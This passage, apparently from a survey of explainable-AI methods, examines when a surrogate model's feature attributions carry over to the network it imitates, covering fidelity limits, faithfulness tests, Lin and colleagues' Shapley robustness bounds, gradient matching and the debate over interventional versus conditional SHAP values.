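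Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, found much closer agreement. They used smaller Llamas to approximate the attributions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with less compute. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the sentence attributions of an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the large model, and those of a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. The squared correlations are about 0.88 and 0.77, compared with a median of 0.45 for the small Llama and larger models in the same family on BoolQ.

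The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. In the AttriBoT experiment, both models scored the large model's answer, and a sentence's attribution was the drop in that answer's log-probability when the sentence was removed. If the answer is a name that appears in only one sentence, removing that sentence should make the name much less likely under any competent model. A few large effects like this can produce a high correlation even if the models disagree about all the others. These questions resemble the high-support prompts in BoolQ, where the open surrogates also did well.

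Two models that respond alike to one intervention may respond differently to another. In a further experiment, Chlenski and colleagues asked models to judge whether a statement follows from a passage, and rewrote the instructions at the start of the prompt instead of deleting sentences. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI, gave very similar answers under the new instructions, with a prediction fidelity of 0.84, but the shifts that the rewriting caused in their log-odds were only weakly correlated ($r^2$ of about 0.1).

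### Attributions that match human-checked labels

Some researchers judge attributions against labels that people have checked, instead of against the network. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) did this for AI agents in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. They used language models to search an agent's history for the step that provided the basis for an action, such as the policy clause that allowed the agent to cancel a flight booking. For the labels, a language model proposed the correct step for each action and people reviewed the proposals.

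One experiment used an agent that ran on Qwen3.5-9B and compared five models as the searcher, including Qwen3.5-9B itself. Two models from the Granite family were much worse than Qwen at reproducing the agent's actions but better at finding the annotated step, so how well a model matched the agent's outputs was again a poor guide to the quality of its attributions.

But the result also shows that the labels measure something other than attribution fidelity. A perfect surrogate would by definition reproduce the attributions that a given method computes for Qwen's own action, so a Granite model could not score higher than Qwen if the labels measured fidelity. The paper's stated target is the basis for an action in the visible history, as distinct from the causes inside the model. That may be exactly what an auditor needs to check whether a policy permitted a cancellation, but someone who wants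 to know why the agent cancelled needs evidence about the agent itself.

### What a fitted surrogate can miss

Fitting a surrogate to a network usually makes their outputs agree more closely, but the two can still produce those outputs for different reasons. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) explained six networks that score school essays. They described each essay with 61 measurements, such as sentence length and range of vocabulary, and fitted random forests to predict each network's scores from these measurements. On essays not used for fitting, the forests reproduced 81–95% of the variation in the networks' scores. Hemenway and Wolfe then computed SHAP values for the forests to see which measurements mattered most.

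Checking fidelity first is good practice, and Hemenway and Wolfe say that a surrogate does not reveal the network's internal computations. But fidelity alone does not show that a network's grades depend on a particular measurement. The networks take the essay's text as input, not the 61 measurements. Some measurements are also built from others. "Analytical sophistication", for example, combines measures of vocabulary, academic words and sentence complexity. A forest could predict almost equally well from the combined measurement or from its parts, and SHAP would attribute the predictions to whichever the forest happened to use.

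A direct test would be to edit essays so that one quality changes and grade them again with the network.

A surrogate can also miss whatever makes the network worth using. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, a linear surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but predicted actual costs worse than an ordinary linear regression. However faithful it is to the network, a linear surrogate can at best match the regression on the data the regression was fitted to, because ordinary regression finds the linear formula with the smallest squared error on that data. If the network is more accurate than the regression, the extra accuracy must come from the part of its behaviour that a linear surrogate leaves out.

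The part of a network's behavior that a surrogate misses can matter a great deal to an individual. Suppose a network predicts high costs only for smokers over 50. A linear surrogate would spread this effect across smoking and age, and a 30-year-old smoker would be told that smoking had raised their predicted cost when it had made no difference.

A low fidelity score sometimes makes it clear that a surrogate is a poor explanation of a network. Eshbaugh also trained a network on a wavy curve, $y=x\sin x$ plus noise, and the network explained 98% of the variance. The best linear surrogate reproduced none of the network's variation, so it was clearly unsuitable as an explanation. The insurance surrogate's shortcomings are easier to miss because its fidelity score is 92%.

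A surrogate's fidelity can fall while its accuracy relative to the network improves. Eshbaugh trained the house-price models only on middle-income areas. When he tested them on poor areas, the linearity score fell from about 0.65 to 0.29. Yet the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices exceeded the network's by only 0.128, down from 0.199.

Fidelity also does not prevent deliberate misuse. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed that a list of simple rules could match 90.8% of an unfair model's decisions while looking less than half as unfair.

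### Tests of faithfulness that disagree

If matching outputs is not enough, researchers can test the explanation on the network itself. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the network behaves on a given input, but they test this in several ways. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

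Their example is a model with four features and an output score of 20. Removing a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one it is. Three explanations give the features different attributions:

| Explanation | Attributions | Top two features | Error on single removals | Score with only the top two | Score without the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 1 | 6 |
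| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **7** | 5 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | **1** |

*Infidelity* measures how well the attributions predict changes in the score, here the effect of removing each feature alone. Explanation A predicts these changes exactly. *Sufficiency* measures how much of the score remains when only the features ranked most important are kept, and B scores best. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the score falls when the features ranked most important are removed. C scores best here, although it ranks feature 1 third and removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by far the most.

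All three tests measure the model correctly. Different explanations score best on them because the features interact, so the effect of removing two features together is not the sum of their separate effects. If the effects added up, an explanation that listed each effect correctly would score best on every test.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete until someone says what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons would test that claim, and how to combine the results. They think the intended use should guide these choices, though it may not settle all of them. In the United States, for example, lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. When they examined one bank's proposed method for choosing those reasons, Shanklin and colleagues found that the purpose of the notice supported some of the choices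 in the method but did not settle others.

Attribution scores for language models similarly depend on which deletions are tested. If two sentences in a passage each state the answer, deleting either one may change the output very little, so leave-one-out ablation will give both a small attribution. Deleting both might change one model's answer, while another model still answers correctly from what it learned in training. The two models could therefore agree whenever one sentence is deleted and still depend on the passage in different ways.

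## When attributions provably carry over

In the BoolQ experiments, models that gave the same answers often had different attributions. Giving the same answer is a weak kind of agreement, because models with log-odds of 0.2 and 6 both answer "true". If two models' outputs are instead numerically close on every altered input that an attribution method uses, their attributions must also be close. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove this in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* for a family of methods that includes Shapley values and the deletion of single sentences.

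### Attribution by removal

A removal-based method takes features away from an input, runs the model on what is left, and turns the changes in output into a score for each feature. It fills each gap with another value. Let $x_S$ be the features in a set $S$ that keep their original values. The model's output given only those features is

$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_S}\big[f(x_S,z)\big]$$

where $z$ stands for the fill-in values and $q_S$ is the distribution they come from. Lin and colleagues consider three choices of $q_S$. Baseline removal uses one fixed value per feature, such as its average (or, for a deleted sentence, no text at all). Marginal removal copies values from random records in the data, ignoring the known features, and averages the outputs. Conditional removal also averages, but only over values that could occur together with the known features, which can give very different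 attributions when features are correlated.

The method then has to combine these outputs into scores. Leave-one-out ablation, as we saw, underrates two sentences that each state the answer. The Shapley value avoids the problem by revealing the features one at a time and averaging over every possible order:

$$\phi_i(f)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v_f(S\cup\{i\})-v_f(S)\big]$$

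Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a network's log-odds are 3 if the passage contains at least one of two sentences and 0 if it contains neither. Leave-one-out ablation gives both sentences an attribution of 0. The Shapley calculation averages over both orders of adding the sentences. In each order, the sentence added first raises the log-odds by 3 and the other adds nothing, so each sentence gets 1.5.

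### Why small output gaps give small attribution gaps

Written out for two sentences, the Shapley value of the first is

$$\phi_1(f)=\tfrac12 v_f(\{1\})-\tfrac12 v_f(\varnothing)+\tfrac12 v_f(\{1,2\})-\tfrac12 v_f(\{2\})$$

This is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, and the weights are the same for every model. Shapley values are therefore linear in the outputs, and the difference between two models' Shapley values is the Shapley value of the difference between the models:

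$$\phi_i(f)-\phi_i(g)=\phi_i(f-g)$$

Now suppose that $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every filled-in input. Averaging over fill-in values cannot increase the gap, so $v_f(S)$ and $v_g(S)$ also differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every $S$. Each bracket in the Shapley formula subtracts one such output from another, so the two models' brackets differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. The fractions in front of the brackets add up to 1, which means the whole sum also differs by at most $2\varepsilon$:

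$$|\phi_i(f)-\phi_i(g)|\le 2\varepsilon$$

The table gives an example in which the surrogate is never off by more than 0.1.

| Sentences left in the passage | Network's log-odds | Surrogate's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.1 |
| First only | 3 | 2.9 |
| Second only | 3 | 3.1 |
| Both | 3 | 2.9 |
| **Shapley value of the first sentence** | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| **Shapley value of the second sentence** | 1.5 | 1.5 |

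The error for the first sentence is 0.2, exactly $2\varepsilon$, so no smaller bound holds for a single feature. The error for the second sentence is 0 because one feature's error can reach $2\varepsilon$ only if the gap between the models depends on that feature alone, which leaves no error for the others.

The argument holds whatever the features are. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) gives the same bound for a method that divides credit among training examples instead of input features.

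### The theorem

Lin and colleagues combine the errors for all the features into one distance, the square root of the sum of their squares. If each of $d$ errors is at most $2\varepsilon$, this distance is at most $\sqrt{d\cdot 4\varepsilon^2}=2\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$. Their Theorem 2 is

$$\|\phi(f)-\phi(g)\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\;\|f-g\|$$

where $\|f-g\|$ is the largest gap between the two models' outputs. For baseline and marginal removal, this is the largest gap over all possible inputs, because the fill-in values can produce records that would never occur. For conditional removal it is the largest gap on the data manifold, since that method only produces realistic records.

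The same formula holds for leave-one-out ablation and for the Banzhaf value, a variant of the Shapley value that weights every set of features equally. LIME depends on more settings, but Lin and colleagues calculated that with its default weights and no limit on the number of features, it is nearly identical to the Banzhaf value for inputs with 10 to 25 features. The theorem also covers groups of features, such as image patches, with $d$ as the number of groups.

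If a network has 10 features and its surrogate is never off by more than 0.02, the combined distance is at most $2\sqrt{10}\times 0.02\approx 0.126$, and each of the surrogate's Shapley values is within 0.04 of the network's.

Two features also have the same order for the network as for the surrogate if the surrogate's Shapley values for them are more than 0.04 apart. The difference between two Shapley values is a weighted average of $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})$ over sets $S$ that contain neither feature, so it also changes by at most $2\varepsilon = 0.04$ between the surrogate and the network. If the surrogate's values are 0.30 for income and 0.25 for age, income must also have the larger Shapley value for the network.

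To test the difference between the two distances, Lin and colleagues built a version of the thermometer problem with four features, the first two always equal, and two logistic regressions with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1). The models agree on all realistic data, so by the theorem, their attributions should be identical under conditional removal. The measured difference was close to zero under conditional removal but could be large under baseline and marginal removal. When they made the first two features less correlated, the advantage of conditional removal shrank.

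The theorem guarantees that the two models get similar scores under a given method, but not that the scores are informative. Here, conditional removal gives both models the same attributions even though they use different thermometers.

### When the models agree on only some of the inputs

A surrogate usually matches its network well in one region and has no guarantee elsewhere. Lin and colleagues cover this case in their Lemma 4. Suppose all outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$, the models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ inside some region, and a share $Q$ of the filled-in inputs falls inside it. Then

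$$|v_f(S)-v_g(S)|\le \varepsilon\,Q+2B\,(1-Q)$$

Outside the region the models could be at opposite extremes, so the bound has to allow a gap of $2B$ there.

With $B=1$, $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $Q=0.3$, the bound is $0.006+1.4\approx 1.41$. This is too loose to be useful, since two outputs between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2 anyway. Making the surrogate perfect inside the region would only lower the bound to 1.4. Lowering it to 0.1 would require about 96% of the filled-in inputs to fall inside the region. A surrogate with very high fidelity on real data can therefore give badly wrong attributions if the attribution method fills in features with values that mostly produce unrealistic inputs.

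Lin and colleagues say the main limitation of their results is that they are conservative. The bounds hold for the worst possible pair of models, and the errors for real pairs may be much smaller. With two or more features, the combined bound for Shapley values can't be reached, because an error of $2\varepsilon$ in one attribution forces the errors in the others to zero. Leave-one-out ablation reaches its combined bound if the surrogate is too high by $\varepsilon$ on the full input and too low by $\varepsilon$ on every input with one feature removed, since every attribution is then off by $2\varepsilon$.

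Their experiments also show how loose such bounds can be. A companion theorem bounds how much attributions change when the input changes and the model stays the same. The measured changes were always below this bound, often well below it. When two features were perfectly correlated, the bound for conditional removal was infinite, but the measured changes were finite.

Another experiment replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer. The correlation between the old and new removal-based attributions fell to nearly zero. For two gradient-based methods on a wine-quality dataset, it stayed around 0.5 even after every layer was random. This is a good result for removal-based methods, but the theorem does not explain it, because the theorem only limits how far attributions can move when a model changes and would still hold if they didn't move at all.

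The theorem also assumes exact averages over the fill-in values, but in practice people estimate them by sampling. Lin and colleagues give another bound, which implies that about 18,400 samples are enough to be 95% sure that one such estimate is within 0.02 of the exact average, for outputs between −1 and 1. Baseline removal needs no sampling because it uses a single fill-in value.

### Why a fidelity score is not enough

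The theorem requires a limit on the largest gap between the models, but common fidelity scores are averages. Suppose a surrogate matches its network exactly on 99% of inputs and is off by 1 on the rest. If the network's outputs have variance 1, the surrogate reproduces 99% of the variance. But the largest gap, $\varepsilon$, is 1, so a Shapley value could be off by as much as 2. Classification accuracy is weaker still, since two models that assign probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 to the same class count as agreeing.

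In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, for example, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network to imitate a wavy function of one variable from 1,000 samples. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, nearly 70 times higher.

Taking more samples is generally impractical. Berner and colleagues prove that the number needed to guarantee a small worst-case error can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, while a small average error needs only polynomially many. For networks with 15 inputs, seven layers and weights no larger than 2, guaranteeing an error of at most 1/1024 everywhere would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. Choosing the samples cleverly does not help. But the result applies to the hardest networks of a given size, and to people who can only query them. Someone who has the weights, or knows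 that the network is unusually simple, may be able to prove a bound another way.

A certificate can also bound an average. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) gives guaranteed limits on how often a model and its surrogate disagree on new data. For compressed versions of the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2, the limit was about 2%. This does not mean that $\varepsilon=0.02$, because the models can still differ by any amount on 2% of inputs, and the limit does not cover altered inputs from outside the data distribution. Lin and colleagues suggest that attributions should carry over after accurate compression, but their theorem supports this only if "accurate" means a small worst-case gap.

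Explaining a single prediction doesn't require a worst-case bound over all inputs. With baseline removal and 10 features, the Shapley formula uses only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ filled-in inputs, so a developer could run both models on all of them and find the exact value of $\varepsilon$. But the developer could then compute the network's own Shapley values from its outputs, which makes the surrogate unnecessary. With 30 features there are more than a billion filled-in inputs, too many to check in practice.

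An average can be enough if it covers the right inputs. It follows from the Shapley formula that

$$|\phi_i(f)-\phi_i(g)|\le 2\,\mathbb{E}_T\,|v_f(T)-v_g(T)|$$

where $T$ is a random set of features. To draw it, shuffle the features, keep those that come before $i$, and include $i$ itself half the time. A developer can estimate this average by sampling. The usual fidelity score is an average over complete, real records, which may contain none of these inputs.

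In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) fit their surrogate to the right inputs. They were explaining networks that predict the properties of molecules, with each atom as a feature. For each molecule, they replaced random sets of atoms with average values, recorded the network's outputs, and fitted a surrogate whose structure follows the molecule's bonds. They could calculate the network's exact Shapley values for molecules with at most 20 atoms. On these molecules in one dataset, the surrogate's Shapley values had an average cosine similarity of 0.993 with the network's (1 would mean they were proportional). The surrogate's $R^2$ on held-out altered molecules was a good indicator of how accurate its Shapley values were.

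It was a less reliable guide to interactions, which measure how much the effect of one atom depends on others. Heidari and Rabusseau prove that an interaction score for $k$ features can be off by as much as $2^k\varepsilon$, and warn that it can be wrong even when $R^2$ is high. For interactions among three atoms, the cosine similarity was only 0.48 when they chose the altered molecules uniformly at random. It rose to 0.91 when they added sets that differed by a few neighbouring atoms.

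Linearity also lets a developer correct an imperfect surrogate. Since $\phi_i(f)=\phi_i(g)+\phi_i(f-g)$, the developer can calculate the first term from the surrogate and estimate the second by querying both models on a sample of filled-in inputs. If the surrogate is good, $f-g$ is small and a modest sample may be enough. The surrogate saves computation, and the corrected estimate is right on average even if the surrogate is poor. Heidari and Rabusseau mention two existing methods that correct a surrogate's errors this way.

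### Gradients have no such guarantee

Many attribution methods, especially for images, use gradients instead of removal. The gradient of a network lists its slopes, meaning how fast the output changes as each input changes by a tiny amount. Two models can have nearly identical outputs everywhere and completely different slopes. Take any smooth network $f$ with one input and let

$$g(x)=f(x)+\varepsilon\sin(x/\varepsilon^2)$$

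The sine stays between -1 and 1, so the outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The slopes differ by $\cos(x/\varepsilon^2)/\varepsilon$, which can be as large as $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the outputs are within 0.01 of each other, but the slopes can differ by 100. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 brings the outputs closer together and raises the largest gap between the slopes to 1,000.

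Shapley values and gradients are both linear in the model's outputs, but how much they can amplify output errors also depends on the size of their weights. A slope is approximately $(f(x+h)-f(x))/h$ for a tiny step $h$. If both outputs are off by $\varepsilon$, the slope can be off by $2\varepsilon/h$, which grows without limit as the step shrinks. Shapley values avoid this problem because their formula never divides by a small number, which would make the weights large.

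A surrogate's gradient can be wrong even without rapid wiggles. If a network computes $f(x)=x$ between 0 and 1, a decision tree with 50 leaves can approximate it with a staircase that is never off by more than 0.01. The tree's slope is 0 everywhere except at the jumps, while the network's slope is 1. Someone who read the tree's gradient would conclude that the input has no effect, although the tree's Shapley value for that input is within 0.02 of the network's.

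The problem is worse in higher dimensions, because data don't constrain slopes in directions that lead off the data manifold. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that two classifiers can agree on all realistic data and still have almost unrelated gradients.

Something similar but milder happens in ordinary distillation, where developers train a small "student" network to copy a large "teacher". *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) compared the two on images and found that a student's attributions could highlight roughly the right part of the picture but differ from the teacher's at the pixel level, which a check of only the coarse maps would miss.

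A further assumption gives a guarantee for gradients. If the gap between two models is at most $\varepsilon$ along a whole line, and the slope of that gap changes at a rate of at most $M$, then the models' slopes along the line differ by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon M}$. For $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $M=1$, this is 0.2. But ReLU networks, which are common, consist of linear pieces that meet at sharp corners. The slope jumps at these corners, so no finite $M$ exists.

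### Training a surrogate to match slopes

If a surrogate's slopes matter, its developer can train it to match them. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*. In its simplest form, their method minimises

$$\sum_x \big(g(x)-f(x)\big)^2+\big\|\nabla g(x)-\nabla f(x)\big\|^2$$

where $\nabla$ denotes the gradient. They used a version of it to copy agents that play the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders into smaller networks. On game states that they had kept out of training, the copies chose actions more like the original agents' than copies trained on outputs alone, although the gain on Pong was small. On seven standard mathematical test functions, slope matching reduced the error for six. The exception was a very bumpy function, on which it did worse until there was enough data to capture the bumps.

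Slopes can matter even when a surrogate fits the outputs well. In *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026), an optimiser used a surrogate to choose steps towards the minimum of a function, then checked each step on the function itself. Over 117 problems, 70% of the steps passed when the surrogate was trained on both values and slopes, compared with 15% when it was trained on values alone. The optimiser solved 66 problems with the values-only surrogate, one fewer than it solved without a surrogate.

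A surrogate whose slopes match the original network's at the training points can still have different slopes between them. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can have any chosen values and gradients on a finite set of points. A perfect training score on slopes or outputs therefore does not determine the slopes elsewhere, and developers have to measure agreement on fresh inputs.

The computation needed to match slopes depends on access to the network's weights. A classifier that sorts colour images of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 classes has about 150 million slopes per image. Czarnecki and colleagues avoid computing them all by matching the slopes of a random combination of the outputs. Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, use only the slopes of the output for the correct class. Both shortcuts take little computation for people who have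 the weights, because one backward pass gives all the slopes of a single output.

People who can only query the network have to estimate each slope from extra queries, which they could instead use to get new training points. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) compares these two uses of a fixed budget in a simple type of network. If one slope uses as much of the budget as one new output, then in the limit the paper studies, the only benefit of matching slopes is a lower chance of large errors on a measure that includes slopes.

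Srinivas and Fleuret also found a way to match slopes without calculating any. If $\xi$ is a small amount of random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each input, then for ReLU networks

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(f(x+\xi)-g(x+\xi))^2\big]\approx\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2+\sigma^2\,\big\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla g(x)\big\|^2$$

Matching outputs on noisy copies of the data is therefore almost the same as matching outputs and slopes on the original inputs. This requires only queries to the original network, but each input needs many noisy copies to cover all the directions.

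When an explanation works by removing features, the natural approach is to train the surrogate on inputs with features removed. *Learning to Focus* (2025) does this for language models. The student learns to match the teacher's output both on full instructions and on instructions without certain distracting words. The goal was a better student, but the same training would suit a surrogate used for removal-based explanations, as long as it covered the deletions that the explanation uses. Removing only distracting words leaves out most of the deletions in a Shapley calculation, and each altered instruction requires another run of the teacher.

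*Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) intervenes inside both the teacher and the student. It copies internal activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and trains the student so that its output changes as the teacher's does. This brings the student's mechanism closer to the teacher's, but it requires access to the teacher's internals and deciding in advance which of the student's neurons correspond to which of the teacher's.

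These methods work best for surrogates flexible enough to copy the network's responses, which are usually neural networks themselves. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere and a decision tree has no slopes to train, so neither can match a network's changing slopes over a wide range of inputs. The surrogates that are easiest to read therefore benefit least from this kind of training.

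## SHAP when inputs are correlated

A surrogate's Shapley values are close to the original network's if the two models agree on the filled-in inputs that the calculation uses. When features are correlated, different methods of filling in missing features produce very different inputs, so the inputs on which the models must agree depend on the method. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about which method is right. The version of SHAP that transfers most easily between models also reveals the least about which inputs the network uses.

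### Two versions of the Shapley value

Write $\bar S$ for the features that are not in $S$. The two versions assign different outputs to a record in which only the features in $S$ are known:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

Interventional Shapley values use $v_{\text{int}}$, which removes features without taking the known features into account (marginal removal). Conditional Shapley values use $v_{\text{cond}}$, which does take them into account (conditional removal). The two are equal if the features are independent.

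The two thermometers show how far apart they can be. The network returns $x_1$, the surrogate returns $x_2$, both readings average 0, and their correlation $\rho$ is 0.99. Suppose that both thermometers read 1, and that the readings are jointly normal, so that someone who sees only $x_2$ should expect $x_1$ to be $0.99\,x_2$. The network's outputs are then:

| Known readings | Interventional output | Conditional output |
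|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.99 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When only $x_2$ is known, the interventional version replaces $x_1$ with readings from random days, which average 0. The conditional version uses readings from days when the second thermometer read 1, and on those days the first averaged 0.99.

With two features, the Shapley value averages over two orders. The conditional values for the network are

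$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.99)=0.505,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.99-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.495$$

or $1-\rho/2$ and $\rho/2$ for any correlation. The same calculation for the surrogate swaps the two features:

| Values for ($x_1$, $x_2$) at the point (1, 1) | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Conditional | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

At this point the conditional values put the thermometer that the network uses slightly ahead, but they don't do so reliably. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula for linear models, which for this network reduces to $\phi_1=x_1-\rho x_2/2$ and $\phi_2=\rho x_2/2$. If the first thermometer reads 0.1 and the second reads 0.2, a typical difference for this pair, the conditional values are 0.001 and 0.099, so nearly all the credit goes to the thermometer that the network ignores.

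By this formula, the unused thermometer gets the larger share on about 45% of days. At a correlation of 0.85, that would fall to 32%. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) found a similar rate by simulation in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. Conditional values ranked the unused feature first for more than 30% of 500 test points, while interventional values never did.

### What a surrogate has to match

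Explaining the network with the surrogate's conditional SHAP values would give an error of only 0.01 per feature at (1, 1), but using the surrogate's interventional values would attribute the network's output to the wrong thermometer.

The conditional SHAP values carry over from the surrogate to the original network because they do not identify which input a model uses. If the correlation were exactly 1, the two models would agree on every real record, so a method that used only real records could not give attributions of (1, 0) to one and (0, 1) to the other. Finding out which thermometer a model uses requires its output on records where the thermometers disagree, such as (1, −1), so the surrogate must match the original network on those records too.

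The thermometer surrogate is badly wrong about records whose two readings don't go together. On real data, its mean squared disagreement with the network is 0.02. If we shuffle the second reading so that it no longer goes with the first, the disagreement rises to 2. That is twice the variance of the network's output, so always guessing the average would do better. A developer who wants to report a surrogate's interventional SHAP values can therefore get a useful warning by measuring fidelity on shuffled records as well as real ones.

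Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the argument in general form in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. Correlated data obey constraints, such as $x_1-x_2=0$ for two perfect thermometers. Adding a multiple of $x_1-x_2$ to one of the network's inputs changes the network's formula but not its output on any real record. Every network therefore belongs to a large class of functions that give the same outputs on real data. These functions have the same conditional SHAP values but can have different interventional ones.

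Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the recorded sex changed. The retrained network was as accurate as the original, at 85%, and made the same prediction for over 98.5% of people. Averaged over the data, the interventional value for sex fell to zero, but the conditional values of the two networks stayed similar.

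Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional values can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. An auditor who saw only the zero might indeed think that the retraining had greatly changed people's predictions. However, the zero correctly shows that the retrained network does not respond to the sex field itself. The conditional value depends on whether knowing someone's sex helps to predict the network's output, and it still does if the network relies on other fields that correlate with sex.

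They also say that models that behave equivalently on the data have the same gender bias. That follows if the models agree on everyone, but a 1.5% disagreement rate would cover about 700 of the 49,000 people in the data, and most of those 700 could be of one sex. Directly comparing each network's predictions for men and women would settle this better than either kind of Shapley value.

Agreement on most real records does not guarantee similar conditional values either. Taufiq and colleagues prove that if two models agree only on a region containing less than 100% of the data, there is no limit to how far apart their conditional outputs can be. If both models output probabilities, the difference can't exceed 1, but it can still be large. When few people share a combination of known features, the models may disagree about all of those people, and the conditional output averages over only them.

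### The case for interventional values

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that interventional values are conceptually right. It distinguishes a feature of the world, such as a person's actual income, from the number entered into the model. Actual income may be tied to age and education in complicated ways, but anyone can change the number in the income field without touching the other fields. We can calculate the causal effect of this change on the model's output without knowing how income works in the world. To do so, we fix the income field and let the others vary as they normally do, which gives $v_{\text{int}}$.

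Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP with conditional outputs when they introduced it in 2017. Because these are hard to compute, their KernelSHAP software assumed that features were independent, and therefore computed interventional values. Janzing and colleagues thought this shortcut was better than the definition, and wanted to stop other researchers from trying to correct it.

They also ran experiments on linear models, where they took the true contribution of feature $j$ to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. For a linear model, this is the interventional value. Interventional values were closer to this standard than conditional values on both simulated data and smartphone sensor data. These results show how far conditional values depart from the standard, without testing whether it is the right one.

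In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object to conditional values because these give credit to features the model does not use. In one of their examples, the model computes $y^2$ and ignores $x$. In the data, $x$ equals 5 only in a rare case where $y$ also equals 5. The output for that case is 25, about 22.5 above average, and the conditional values split the 22.5 equally between $x$ and $y$. They found the same problem with a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, where the other seven all received non-zero conditional values. In a fairness audit, this could lead people to believe that a model used a protected feature when it didn't.

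Advocates often cite a theorem that Shapley values are the only scores with certain desirable properties, such as giving zero to a feature that contributes nothing. But the theorem is about $v$, not the network. In the thermometer example, learning $x_2$ moves the conditional output from 0 to 0.99, so $x_2$ does contribute to $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that each choice of $v$ has its own "unique" Shapley values, so the theorem can't determine which $v$ to use.

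Rozenfeld adds that conditional values implicitly assume causal relationships. With two features, they are the average of the values under two causal assumptions. If $x_1$ drives $x_2$, the thermometer network's values are (1, 0). If $x_2$ drives $x_1$, they are (0.01, 0.99). The average is (0.505, 0.495). Both assumptions are false, since the air temperature drives both thermometers. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach is fundamentally flawed. This is a good objection to interpreting conditional values causally, but we can instead interpret them as a measure of how much each feature helps to predict the output, which doesn't require either assumption to be true.

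### The case for conditional values

That second reading is close to the one that Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) defend in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They want $v(S)$ to resemble the model's output when we know only the features in $S$. Of all guesses based on those features, the conditional average has the lowest expected squared error. If someone knows that the second thermometer reads 1, then 0.99 is a much better guess at the network's output than 0. Aas and colleagues warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations even for a linear model. But they measure accuracy by closeness to the conditional values, while Janzing and colleagues measure it by closeness to the interventional ones, so we can't use either side's error figures to choose between the two readings.

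Their other main complaint is that interventional values require the model's output on records that could never occur, such as a 12-year-old with a driving licence. According to *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, the model's output on such records "holds little practical relevance". Training also puts few limits on what a network does with these records, which leaves room for errors and manipulation.

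Frye and colleagues show what conditional values describe when a model is very good. If the network's output equals the true probability of the outcome $y$ given all the features, then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=P(y\mid x_S)$$

and nothing about the particular network remains in the formula. They tested this on survey data about drug use, with a random forest that predicted from ten yes/no answers about other drugs whether someone had taken LSD. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten answers and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These agreed with the conditional values of the original forest.

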